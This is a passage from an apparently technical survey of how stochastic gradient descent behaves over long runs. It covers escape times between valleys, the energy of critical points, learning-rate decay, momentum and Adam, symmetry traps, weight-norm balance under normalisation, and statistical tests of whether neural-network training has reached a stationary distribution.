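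The theory of large deviations, which Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed for randomly perturbed systems, extends this calculation to other kinds of noise. A function of the whole noise distribution replaces the squared term, so the variance alone no longer determines the escape time. In the earlier double well, f(x) = (1 − x²)²/4, with pushes of ±0.55 and γ = 0.1, the exponent is 22.5, compared with 16.5 for Gaussian noise of the same variance. It is larger because a long climb requires a run of draws mostly in one direction, and the pushes have a maximum size. The escape therefore takes about 400 times as long as the Gaussian formula predicts.

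### Energy in place of loss

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, use these costs to work out where the stationary law puts its mass. They represent each connected set of critical points by a node in a graph. The cost Bᵢⱼ is the smallest action of any path from node i to node j. To find the energy Eᵢ of a node, one picks a single outgoing arrow for every other node so that all the arrows lead eventually to i, adds up their costs, and takes the smallest total. For small γ,

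πᵧ(near node i) is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/γ),

up to an error in Eᵢ that one can make as small as desired by reducing γ.

The sum over arrows comes from finite Markov chains, where a state's stationary probability is proportional to a sum over all such trees, each weighted by the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. When these probabilities are exponentially small, the tree with the largest product dominates the sum. For x² + 10 sin x with s = 1, the trees are easy to list.

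| Critical point | Loss | Cheapest tree | Energy | Energy above the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.31 | −7.95 | 3.84 → ridge → −1.31 | 9.6 | 0 |
| 3.84 | 8.32 | −1.31 → ridge → 3.84 | 42.1 | 32.5 |
| Ridge, 1.98 | 13.09 | Each minimum → ridge | 51.6 | 42.1 |

Azizian and colleagues show that, in any dimension, Gaussian noise with constant variance s² in every direction gives Eᵢ = 2fᵢ/s² up to a constant, so differences in energy are exactly 2/s² times the differences in loss. They prove this approximately for Gaussian noise cut off at a large radius, because their theorems require noise that grows at most linearly with distance.

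Azizian and colleagues also prove that the probability outside any fixed neighbourhood of the critical points is exponentially small in 1/γ, and that every saddle or local maximum has exponentially less probability than some minimum. The results hold for every stationary law, so they don't need a proof of uniqueness. But they do assume that all the costs are finite, which excludes chains that cannot cross between valleys, such as those of Shirokoff and Zaleski.

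A diffusion approximation would give a shorter derivation of the same formula, but the usual proofs of its accuracy bound the error only over a fixed span of t. The diffusion needs a time exponential in 1/γ to become stationary, and by then the bound is useless. Azizian and colleagues therefore estimate the transitions of SGD itself. Their simulation on Himmelblau's test function, with 1,000 samples after 20,000 steps, agrees with the predicted concentration. It is a weak test of how probability divides between good and bad minima, because the function's four minima have the same loss.

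### Noise that depends on position

With one parameter and Gaussian noise of variance σ²(x), the cost of a climb becomes

∫ 2f′(x)/σ²(x) dx,

so height gained where the noise is strong costs less. If the variance is a function of the loss alone, the lowest minimum still has the lowest energy, because the energy rises whenever the loss does. Its scale can change a great deal, however. Suppose the variance is f + 0.01. The energy is then 2 log(f + 0.01), and climbing from a loss of 0 to 0.09 costs as much as climbing from 0.09 to 0.99.

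A higher minimum can win, as in the earlier example with noise variances of 4 and 1, when two valleys have different noise at the same loss. Azizian and colleagues consider noise that grows with the loss and is stronger in directions of high curvature, a model they take from experiments on neural networks by Takashi Mori and others. With one parameter, let the variance be hf(x) throughout a valley, where h is the curvature at its minimum. The cost of leaving is

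(2/h) log(f_ridge/f_min).

The exit barrier grows only logarithmically with a valley's depth, but it doubles when the curvature halves. Suppose two valleys share a ridge at a loss of 1. A sharp minimum with curvature 10 and loss 0.001 has an exit barrier of 1.4, and a flat one with curvature 1 and loss 0.1 has an exit barrier of 4.6. At γ = 0.1, the stationary law puts about 10¹⁴ times as much probability on the flat minimum, although its loss is a hundred times higher.

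This preference for flat minima comes from the noise model. With constant isotropic noise, flatness affects the width of the peak around a minimum but not the minimum's energy. The formula breaks down as f_min goes to zero and the exit cost becomes infinite. This limit is interpolation, which the theorems exclude by requiring noise in every direction at every point.

### The time to find the global minimum

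Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, show that SGD takes approximately exp(E/γ) steps on average to come within a small distance of a global minimum, with matching upper and lower bounds on the exponent. E depends on the starting point. It is zero for every starting point exactly when every local minimum is global, and the time is then subexponential.

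Their main example has three valleys in a row. The global minimum p₁ is at one end, the run starts in the middle valley at p₃, and the far end holds a trap, p₅, which is deeper than p₃. A ridge p₂ lies between p₃ and p₁, and a ridge p₄ between p₃ and the trap. One might expect the height from p₃ to p₂ to set the time. Instead, for Gaussian noise of variance s² in each direction,

E = 2(f(p₂) − f(p₅))/s².

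The height of the ridge p₄ does not appear in the mean time because a higher ridge makes the run less likely to fall into the trap but slower to get out, and the two effects cancel. For example, let s = 1 and γ = 0.1, with losses of 0.5, 0, 1 and −0.5 at p₂, p₃, p₄ and p₅. Ignoring the factors in front of the exponentials, a direct crossing takes e¹⁰ steps, or about 22,000. About one run in 22,000 falls into the trap and stays there for e³⁰ steps, or about 10¹³. The mean is therefore around 5 × 10⁸ steps, although nearly every run finishes thousands of times sooner.

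In simulations with 500 runs at each step size, the logarithm of the time grew linearly in 1/γ. A line with the predicted slope explained 97 per cent of the variation, compared with 99 per cent for a freely fitted line. The times formed two clusters, roughly corresponding to runs that went directly to p₁ and runs that visited the trap first.

Azizian and colleagues suggest applying the result to neural networks, since sufficiently wide networks have no bad local minima under some conditions, and those of narrower networks can be shallow. But the result requires the noise to have positive variance in every direction. The gradients of n examples vary in at most n − 1 directions around their mean, so minibatch sampling cannot satisfy this assumption for a model with at least as many parameters as examples.

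### Escape by a single jump

The exponential waiting time assumes light-tailed noise, under which the iterate climbs through many small pushes in the same direction. With heavy-tailed noise, one large gradient can carry it over the ridge. Suppose the noise exceeds u in the right direction with probability u⁻ᵃ. Leaving the valley at 3.84 in one step takes noise of size 1.86/γ, or 37 at γ = 0.05, so the waiting time is about 37ᵃ steps. This is about 230 steps for a = 1.5 and about 51,000 for a = 3, where the noise has finite variance. Halving the step size multiplies this time by 2ᵃ, whereas under Gaussian noise it doubles the exponent in the waiting time.

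*On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) draws the same contrast for diffusions. With Brownian noise, the time to leave a valley is exponential in its height, while with heavy-tailed noise it is polynomial and depends mostly on the valley's width. If SGD's noise is heavy-tailed, it should then spend more time in wide valleys. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) argues against the light-tailed theory because it predicts exploration too slow to explain how quickly SGD finds flat minima in practice. This is suggestive, but in neural networks SGD could also move between regions without crossing high ridges. And with a finite dataset, the sample gradients at any point are bounded, so escaping in one jump requires a batch whose gradient is at least as large as the valley's width divided by γ.

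### Lowering the learning rate during the run

Learning-rate decay can avoid the exponential wait because the run crosses the ridges while the step size is large, and the later decay reduces the noise. On x² + 10 sin x with s = 10, a run with a fixed step size of γ = 0.0005 has an escape exponent of 191, so it stays in the valley where it starts. After a few thousand steps at γ = 0.05, a run has only about a 0.2 per cent probability of being in the worse valley, because it has had ample time to leave and seldom returns. Cutting the step size to 0.0005 then keeps the run in its current valley, which is the better one with high probability, and removes most of the remaining fluctuation.

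An abrupt cut is not good enough when there are many parameters. If the loss is a sum of 1,000 such functions, one for each parameter, about two parameters will typically be in the worse valley after the cut, and all 1,000 will be in the better valley in only about one run in six. A gradual reduction lets the better valley gain probability while crossings are still possible.

Ozgul and colleagues use this to compare running times. Each of their losses is a sum of functions that depend on small, separate blocks of parameters, possibly after a rotation that hides the blocks from the algorithm. To get within ε of the minimum with d parameters, they use a fixed step size γ of order ε/d, since the noise adds about γd/4 to the loss. They prove that for some of these losses, the algorithm takes time exponential in d when every parameter starts in the worse valley.

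Their proof tracks the quantity exp((φ(y) − φ(a))/γ), where y is a single parameter with loss φ that starts at the bad minimum a. This quantity starts at 1, and its mean rises by at most a constant times γ per step while y stays near the bottom of the valley. Apart from rare huge shocks, the loss cannot rise by h until the quantity reaches e^(h/γ), so the climb takes a number of steps exponential in h/γ.

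With a decaying learning rate, the number of gradient evaluations is provably polynomial in d/ε, and the run succeeds with probability at least 2/3. The learning rate starts at a value independent of d and falls in equal decrements to order ε²/d. Each phase starts from a distribution already close to its own stationary law, and the proof uses this head start through a weak Poincaré inequality. An ordinary Poincaré inequality gives a convergence rate that holds from the worst possible start, and that rate is exponentially slow when there are two valleys. The weak version allows a small error term, which in effect ignores a valley of tiny probability as long as the starting distribution doesn't put too much mass there.

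The polynomial bound for SGD depends on an assumption Ozgul and colleagues call spectral transfer. They prove weak Poincaré inequalities for the Langevin diffusion and assume that a step of SGD mixes at least as well, up to a factor no larger than a power of log d. They also assume that the stationary law of SGD stays within a fixed distance of the Gibbs law, as measured by Rényi divergences, which compare densities. They call these requirements mild, but they assume them in their result for two-valley losses. Without spectral transfer, they prove the polynomial bound only for a Langevin algorithm that can take small steps while its noise level is still high. In SGD one number sets both the step size and the noise level, so it has to take large steps during the phase when it needs to cross ridges. It remains unproved whether SGD then mixes as well as the diffusion.

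For a quadratic, the version of the assumption used in the optimisation theorem fails whenever γh is 1/8 or more, because one of the divergences becomes infinite. The allowed step sizes can therefore be too small for quick crossings. Polynomial mixing can also still be very slow. The proof's bound on the mixing time contains a term raised to the power 16(L/m − 1), where L bounds the curvature and m measures how fast the loss grows away from its minimum. For the Rastrigin function, one of the paper's test cases, this exponent is about 316.

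The experiments ran far faster than that. With 400 parameters and a separable double well, the decaying schedule reached the target region after a median of 8 million updates, or 42 seconds. The number of updates that fixed-step runs needed grew roughly exponentially with dimension, and with only 35 parameters they were allowed up to 50 billion. A third test with coupled parameters, which the theorem does not cover, showed the same pattern. However, the fixed-step runs used the final rate of each schedule instead of the best constant rate.

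The Rastrigin function has curvature of about 40 at its minima, so step sizes above roughly 0.05 make them unstable even without noise. Every step size in the comparison with up to 35 parameters was above that level, so the iterates could leave a valley by overshooting as well as by escaping over a barrier.

All three tests used noise with the same variance everywhere, so the deepest valley also had the lowest energy. If the noise depends on position, slow decay should still lead SGD to a valley with low energy, but that valley may be flatter and have a higher loss. If decay is too fast, the run stays in whichever valley it is in when crossings stop, so the outcome depends on the starting point.

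## Do neural networks in training reach a stationary law, and how can one tell?

Ordinary network training breaks most of the conditions under which theorems guarantee that SGD has a unique stationary law. Those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so we have to measure whether training reaches a stationary law. In experiments so far, the loss and the size of the weights often settle within a long run, but the weights themselves usually keep drifting.

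### Real training and the theorems' assumptions

Dissipativity usually has to come from weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − γλ at each step and so adds λ‖θ‖² to ⟨θ, ∇f(θ)⟩. Without weight decay, a classifier that separates its training data can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct label) forever by enlarging its weights. *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (Yaida, 2018) gives this as a case with no stationary law.

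With weight decay, one can prove dissipativity for a common kind of network. Suppose it has D layers of ReLU units, which output max(0, x), no bias terms, and C classes. Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies its outputs by c^D, and cross-entropy is convex in the outputs. Together these facts give

⟨θ, ∇f(θ)⟩ ≥ λ‖θ‖² − D log C.

For three layers, ten classes and λ = 0.0005, every critical point lies within about 118 of the origin. But the gradient grows faster than the theorems' linear growth condition allows, as it did in the earlier two-layer network. The pull from weight decay is also weak, so at γ = 0.1 an offset that nothing else reduces takes 92,000 steps to shrink by 99 per cent.

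The non-convex theorems also exclude the noise from sampling a finite dataset. Most image classifiers are trained on reshuffled data rather than independent samples, while language models trained on most of their data only once come closer to independent sampling. Some language-model schedules also hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and then lower it, but the theory can describe at most the constant phase.

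Few large models use plain SGD. With momentum, the optimiser keeps a velocity y and updates

yₖ₊₁ = βyₖ − γg(θₖ, Zₖ₊₁), θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + yₖ₊₁.

Two runs at the same θ can have different velocities, so only the pair (θ, y) is a Markov chain. Lee, Zummo and Wu (2026), in *A Nonlinear Time-Series Theory for Constant-step SGD with Momentum*, prove that for strongly convex losses and small enough steps, this pair has a unique stationary law and forgets its start geometrically. They use synchronous coupling and follow the shifted position u = θ + βy/(1 − β), which obeys

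uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − (γ/(1 − β)) g(θₖ, Zₖ₊₁).

This is SGD with the larger step γ/(1 − β), except that the gradient is evaluated at θ instead of u. The resulting error is bounded in terms of the velocity, so the proof treats both gaps together.

For small steps, momentum also has the fluctuations of plain SGD with step γ/(1 − β), which is 10γ at β = 0.9. The guaranteed range of steps is much smaller, though. The explicit limit in the paper is

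γ < 2μ(1 − β)²/(L₂²(1 + β)).

At β = 0.9 this is 190 times smaller than the corresponding limit for plain SGD, or 19 times smaller if the comparison uses γ/(1 − β) instead of γ. *Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise* also proves that the pair has a unique stationary law for some non-convex losses with added heavy-tailed noise when the steps are small.

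Adam, the standard optimiser for large models, divides a running average of the gradients by the root of a running average of their squares, so its state is a triple of the weights and these two averages, as *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) points out. The closest ergodicity result is for a continuous-time model in which a prescribed formula replaces the average of squared gradients. Nyström (2026), in *Fokker-Planck analysis and invariant laws for a continuous-time stochastic model*, proves that if the loss is dissipative, its gradient is Lipschitz and the parameters satisfy one of two inequalities, this model has a unique stationary law and converges to it in total variation from every start. The theorem gives no rate and does not cover Adam itself.

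### Sets that SGD cannot leave

Symmetries can rule out a unique stationary law even for plain SGD with independent samples. If two hidden units in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every minibatch gives them the same gradient, so SGD keeps them identical. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, call a set invariant if every run that starts in it stays in it. In the invariant set where the two units match, the network behaves like one with fewer units and can never reach a solution that needs them to differ.

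A model with one parameter shows what can happen near such a set. Let the model predict θ², let the label Z be 1 + s or 1 − s with equal probability, and let the loss be (θ² − Z)²/4. Then

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ(1 − γ(θₖ² − Zₖ₊₁)).

The average loss has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. An iterate at 0 stays there, so the point mass at 0 is stationary for any label noise. Near 0, each step multiplies θ by about 1 + γZ, and the mean of log|1 + γZ| determines whether the iterate moves away.

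For γ = 0.1 and s = 1 this mean is 0.09. Runs that start near 0 move away but keep their sign, so each side of 0 has its own stationary law in addition to the point mass. For s = 5 the mean is −0.02, and almost every run that starts between −2.4 and 2.4 converges to 0. This point is a local maximum of the average loss, but SGD settles there because the noise vanishes at 0 and nowhere else nearby.

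Ramachandran and Sra approximate SGD by a diffusion and give a condition for this kind of trapping. The inward pull must exceed the outward spread from noise by a margin that depends on an exponent α between 0 and 1. When this holds, a run at squared distance Y from the set ever reaches squared distance ε with probability at most (Y/ε)^α. For α = 1/2, a run at a tenth of the escape distance escapes with probability at most 0.1. If the noise is equally strong in two or more directions away from the set, noise alone cannot trap the run, and the gradient or weight decay must supply the pull. The paper also states sufficient conditions for trapping under Adam and AdamW, and measures them on a Transformer that learns modular arithmetic.

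Deep networks have nested symmetries, since units within a block may be interchangeable and so may whole blocks. In Ramachandran and Sra's model, these symmetries cause groups of already merged units to combine in sudden jumps. They report such cascades of merges in small multilayer networks and in the Transformer, with varying statistical support. If training proceeds this way, a run can look stationary between two merges even though the network will simplify further.

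### How normalisation fixes the weight norm

Normalisation layers create a different symmetry, which leads to a calculable steady state. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's signal to a fixed mean and variance over the minibatch, so multiplying the weights that feed into it by a positive constant has almost no effect on the output. Such weights are called scale-invariant and satisfy f(cθ) = f(θ) for every c > 0, as does the loss on each minibatch. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives ⟨θ, g⟩ = 0, so the gradient g is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to θ shows that the gradient at cθ is 1/c times the gradient at θ.

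With weight decay, a step is θₖ₊₁ = (1 − γλ)θₖ − γg. Its two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

‖θₖ₊₁‖² = (1 − γλ)²‖θₖ‖² + γ²‖g‖².

Under a stationary law both squared norms have the same mean, and therefore

(2γλ − γ²λ²) E‖θ‖² = γ²E‖g‖².

Weight decay shrinks the norm and the gradient steps lengthen it. Let r be the typical norm and G the root mean square gradient at norm 1, so that ‖g‖ is about G/r. For small γλ,

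r⁴ ≈ γG²/(2λ).

The effective learning rate, which sets how fast the direction of the weights changes, is γ/r² = √(2γλ)/G. Each step turns the weights by about γG/r² = √(2γλ) radians, whatever the size of the gradients. For γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees.

The norm approaches this balance slowly. The gap between r⁴ and its final value shrinks by a fraction of about 4γλ per step. At these settings, closing 99 per cent of the gap takes 23,000 steps, or 59 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128. With AdamW, the size of a step hardly depends on the size of the gradient, and r² approaches its balance at a rate of about 2γλ per step. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, which are plausible values for a language model, closing 99 per cent of the gap in r² takes about 77,000 steps.

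When the loss is scale-invariant, training without weight decay can only increase the norm of the weights, so the weights have no stationary law unless the gradients vanish. The gradient also grows without limit near the origin, so weights that become too small can jump a long way in one step.

### The loss can settle before the weights do

Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, distinguish between the function a network computes and its weights. They call the product γλ the intrinsic learning rate and conjecture that the function reaches an equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to 1/(γλ), far sooner than the exponential times SGD needs to cross high ridges.

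Their measurements suggested that the weights do not reach equilibrium on that time scale. They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 for thousands of passes and averaged the weights of pairs of networks from the same run. Averaging improved test accuracy by 2 per cent, whereas earlier studies had found no such benefit for networks from different starting points. The run had therefore stayed in one region of the weight space. But it hadn't settled around a single minimum, because the distance between the weights at two times kept growing with the time between them, when it would otherwise have levelled off.

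In a larger test from November 2025, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues trained fully scale-invariant networks over a grid of learning rates and weight decays (*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics …*). They drew every batch of 128 images independently and ran each network for one or two million steps. In their analogy, weight decay is the pressure of a gas, half the squared weight norm is its volume, and gradient noise determines its temperature. The formula for r then takes the form of the ideal gas law.

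The measured norms matched the formula closely, provided that it used the gradient noise measured in each run. The deviations at large γ and λ came mostly from leaving out the full-batch gradient, which also lengthens the weights. The analogy also predicts how the entropy S of the stationary law, a measure of its spread, changes with the two settings:

∂S/∂log γ − ∂S/∂log λ = (d − 1)/2,

where d is the number of parameters. For a slimmed-down ResNet-18 with 43,692 parameters, the largest error was 3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 per cent on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. For a smaller type of convolutional network the errors reached 17.6 and 23.3 per cent, mostly at the edges of the grid. The estimates used only 1,000 to 4,000 weight vectors per run and assumed that the resulting bias was about the same in every run.

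*Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) derives the entropy relation by rescaling, without the analogy with a gas. If γ is multiplied by α, λ is divided by α and the weights are multiplied by √α, the factor 1 − γλ does not change. The gradient shrinks by √α, so the step γg grows by √α, as the weights do. Every run at the old settings therefore corresponds to a run at the new ones that makes the same predictions. The stationary law expands by √α, which raises its entropy by ((d − 1)/2) log α, and differentiating gives the relation. It holds whether or not the stationary law resembles thermal equilibrium. Sadrtdinov and colleagues started these runs with a weight norm of 1 at every setting, so their agreement with the relation does suggest that the norm no longer depended on its initial scale.

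In another of their experiments, which used a ResNet with a trainable output layer and ordinary data augmentation, the formula consistently underestimated the norm because the gradient was no longer exactly perpendicular to the weights. At smaller learning rates and weight decays than those reported, the measured quantities had not stabilised after two million steps. In a wider network that could fit every training image, the loss and the gradient noise levelled off only at the three largest effective learning rates. At smaller ones both kept falling, because the network interpolates the data and the run heads for a minimum instead of a spread-out law. Meanwhile, weight decay slowly shrinks the norm, which may later make the run unstable.

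Itin's experiments comprise 175 runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with independent batches. In the 114 runs that learned, the median ratio between the two sides of the norm balance was 1.004. But in a run of 400,000 steps on CIFAR-100 with momentum, several gradient and curvature measures rose by 10 to 59 per cent over the final 40 per cent of the run. In runs of two million steps, these measures still rose by a median of 4 to 19 per cent, so Itin does not claim full stationarity for these runs. The networks have at most 176,000 parameters, so the results provide little direct evidence about models with billions.

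### Testing a run for stationarity

A flat loss curve is weak evidence of stationarity, because directions with little curvature hardly affect the loss. With curvatures of 1 and 0.001 and γ = 0.1, as before, an offset in the flat direction takes 46,000 steps to shrink by 99 per cent. If only the steep direction has noise, with variance 1, that noise adds 0.026 to the excess loss, while an offset of 1 in the flat direction adds only 0.0005.

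Yaida's test uses the fluctuation-dissipation relation, which equates the stationary means of ⟨θ, g⟩ and γ‖g‖²/2. He trained a fully connected network on MNIST with plain SGD and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with momentum, both with weight decay of 0.01. At a learning rate of γ = 0.1, the running averages of the two sides had converged to each other after 100 passes; this took longer at smaller learning rates. Yaida also used the test to schedule the learning rate, cutting it by 10 per cent whenever the two sides agreed within 1 per cent. This schedule did about as well as one set by hand and better than AMSGrad, a variant of Adam.

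For plain SGD, an exact identity shows how much the test can detect. Expanding ‖θₖ₊₁‖² and adding up K steps gives

average of ⟨θ, g⟩ − average of γ‖g‖²/2 = (‖θ₀‖² − ‖θ_K‖²)/(2γK).

The test therefore only compares the squared norm at the two ends of the window. Any run with bounded weights passes if the window is long enough, whether its data are independent or shuffled. In the example with two curvatures, the two sides of the relation agree within 1 per cent even though 73 per cent of the offset in the flat direction remains. Yaida warns that the relation is necessary but not sufficient for stationarity. He also expects small learning rates to give separate stationary laws around different minima.

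A mismatch between a measured value and its stationary prediction shows that a run has not reached a stationary law only if the relation behind the prediction is exact. For a quadratic loss, the curvature and the sample gradients predict the mean squared true gradient. In Itin's ResNets with γλ up to 0.001, the measured value was typically 0.80 to 0.89 of this prediction for SGD, 0.72 to 0.95 with momentum and 0.71 to 0.89 with AdamW. For SGD, changes in the loss surface within a single step explained most of the shortfall, so the shortfall did not show that the runs had yet to reach a stationary law.

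Georg Pflug proposed another test in 1983, based on the inner product of successive sample gradients. Early in a run both tend to point along the same slope, so the product is positive on average. Near a minimum the iterate overshoots and comes back, and the average turns negative. In the solvable quadratic chain its stationary mean is

−γhs²/(2 − γh).

Jerry Chee and Panos Toulis built a procedure on this in 2018. It keeps a running sum of the products, declares stationarity when the sum becomes negative, and then halves the learning rate. Two years later, Scott Pesme, Aymeric Dieuleveut and Nicolas Flammarion showed that the test can fail even on quadratic losses. The mean of each product is proportional to γ, but its random variation does not shrink as γ does. The last column below gives the number of stationary steps after which the mean of the sum is twice its standard deviation, for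 h = s = 1.

| Step size γ | Steps for the offset to fall a hundredfold | Steps for Pflug's signal to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 160,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 16 million |

With d independent parameters of equal curvature and noise, the last column is d times smaller, but it still grows like 1/γ². False alarms are also a problem. If a stationary run at γ = 0.1 continues at γ = 0.01, its variance after 50 steps is still more than four times the new stationary value, but Pflug's sum is negative in roughly four runs out of ten. Pesme and colleagues propose tracking how far the parameters have moved from where they were when the current learning rate began. This distance grows at first and levels off once the run has settled.

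None of these tests can distinguish a run that has settled locally from one that has mixed. On x² + 10 sin x with γ = 0.05 and unit noise, a run in the valley at 3.84 satisfies the fluctuation-dissipation relation, and Pflug's signal becomes detectable after about 90 steps, even though almost all of the stationary law's mass is in the other valley.

Comparing runs from different starting points can reveal whether they have reached the same stationary law. Itin found that SGD and momentum runs with the same settings but different random seeds mostly differed by 3 to 10 per cent in squared weight norm, although the statistical errors were only 0.1 to 1 per cent. Either the runs were too short or they had reached different stationary laws. AdamW runs agreed within 2 per cent. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the usual random initialisation may put every run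 in the same region. On x² + 10 sin x, ten runs that start at random between 2.5 and 6 would all settle in the shallower valley and agree almost perfectly.
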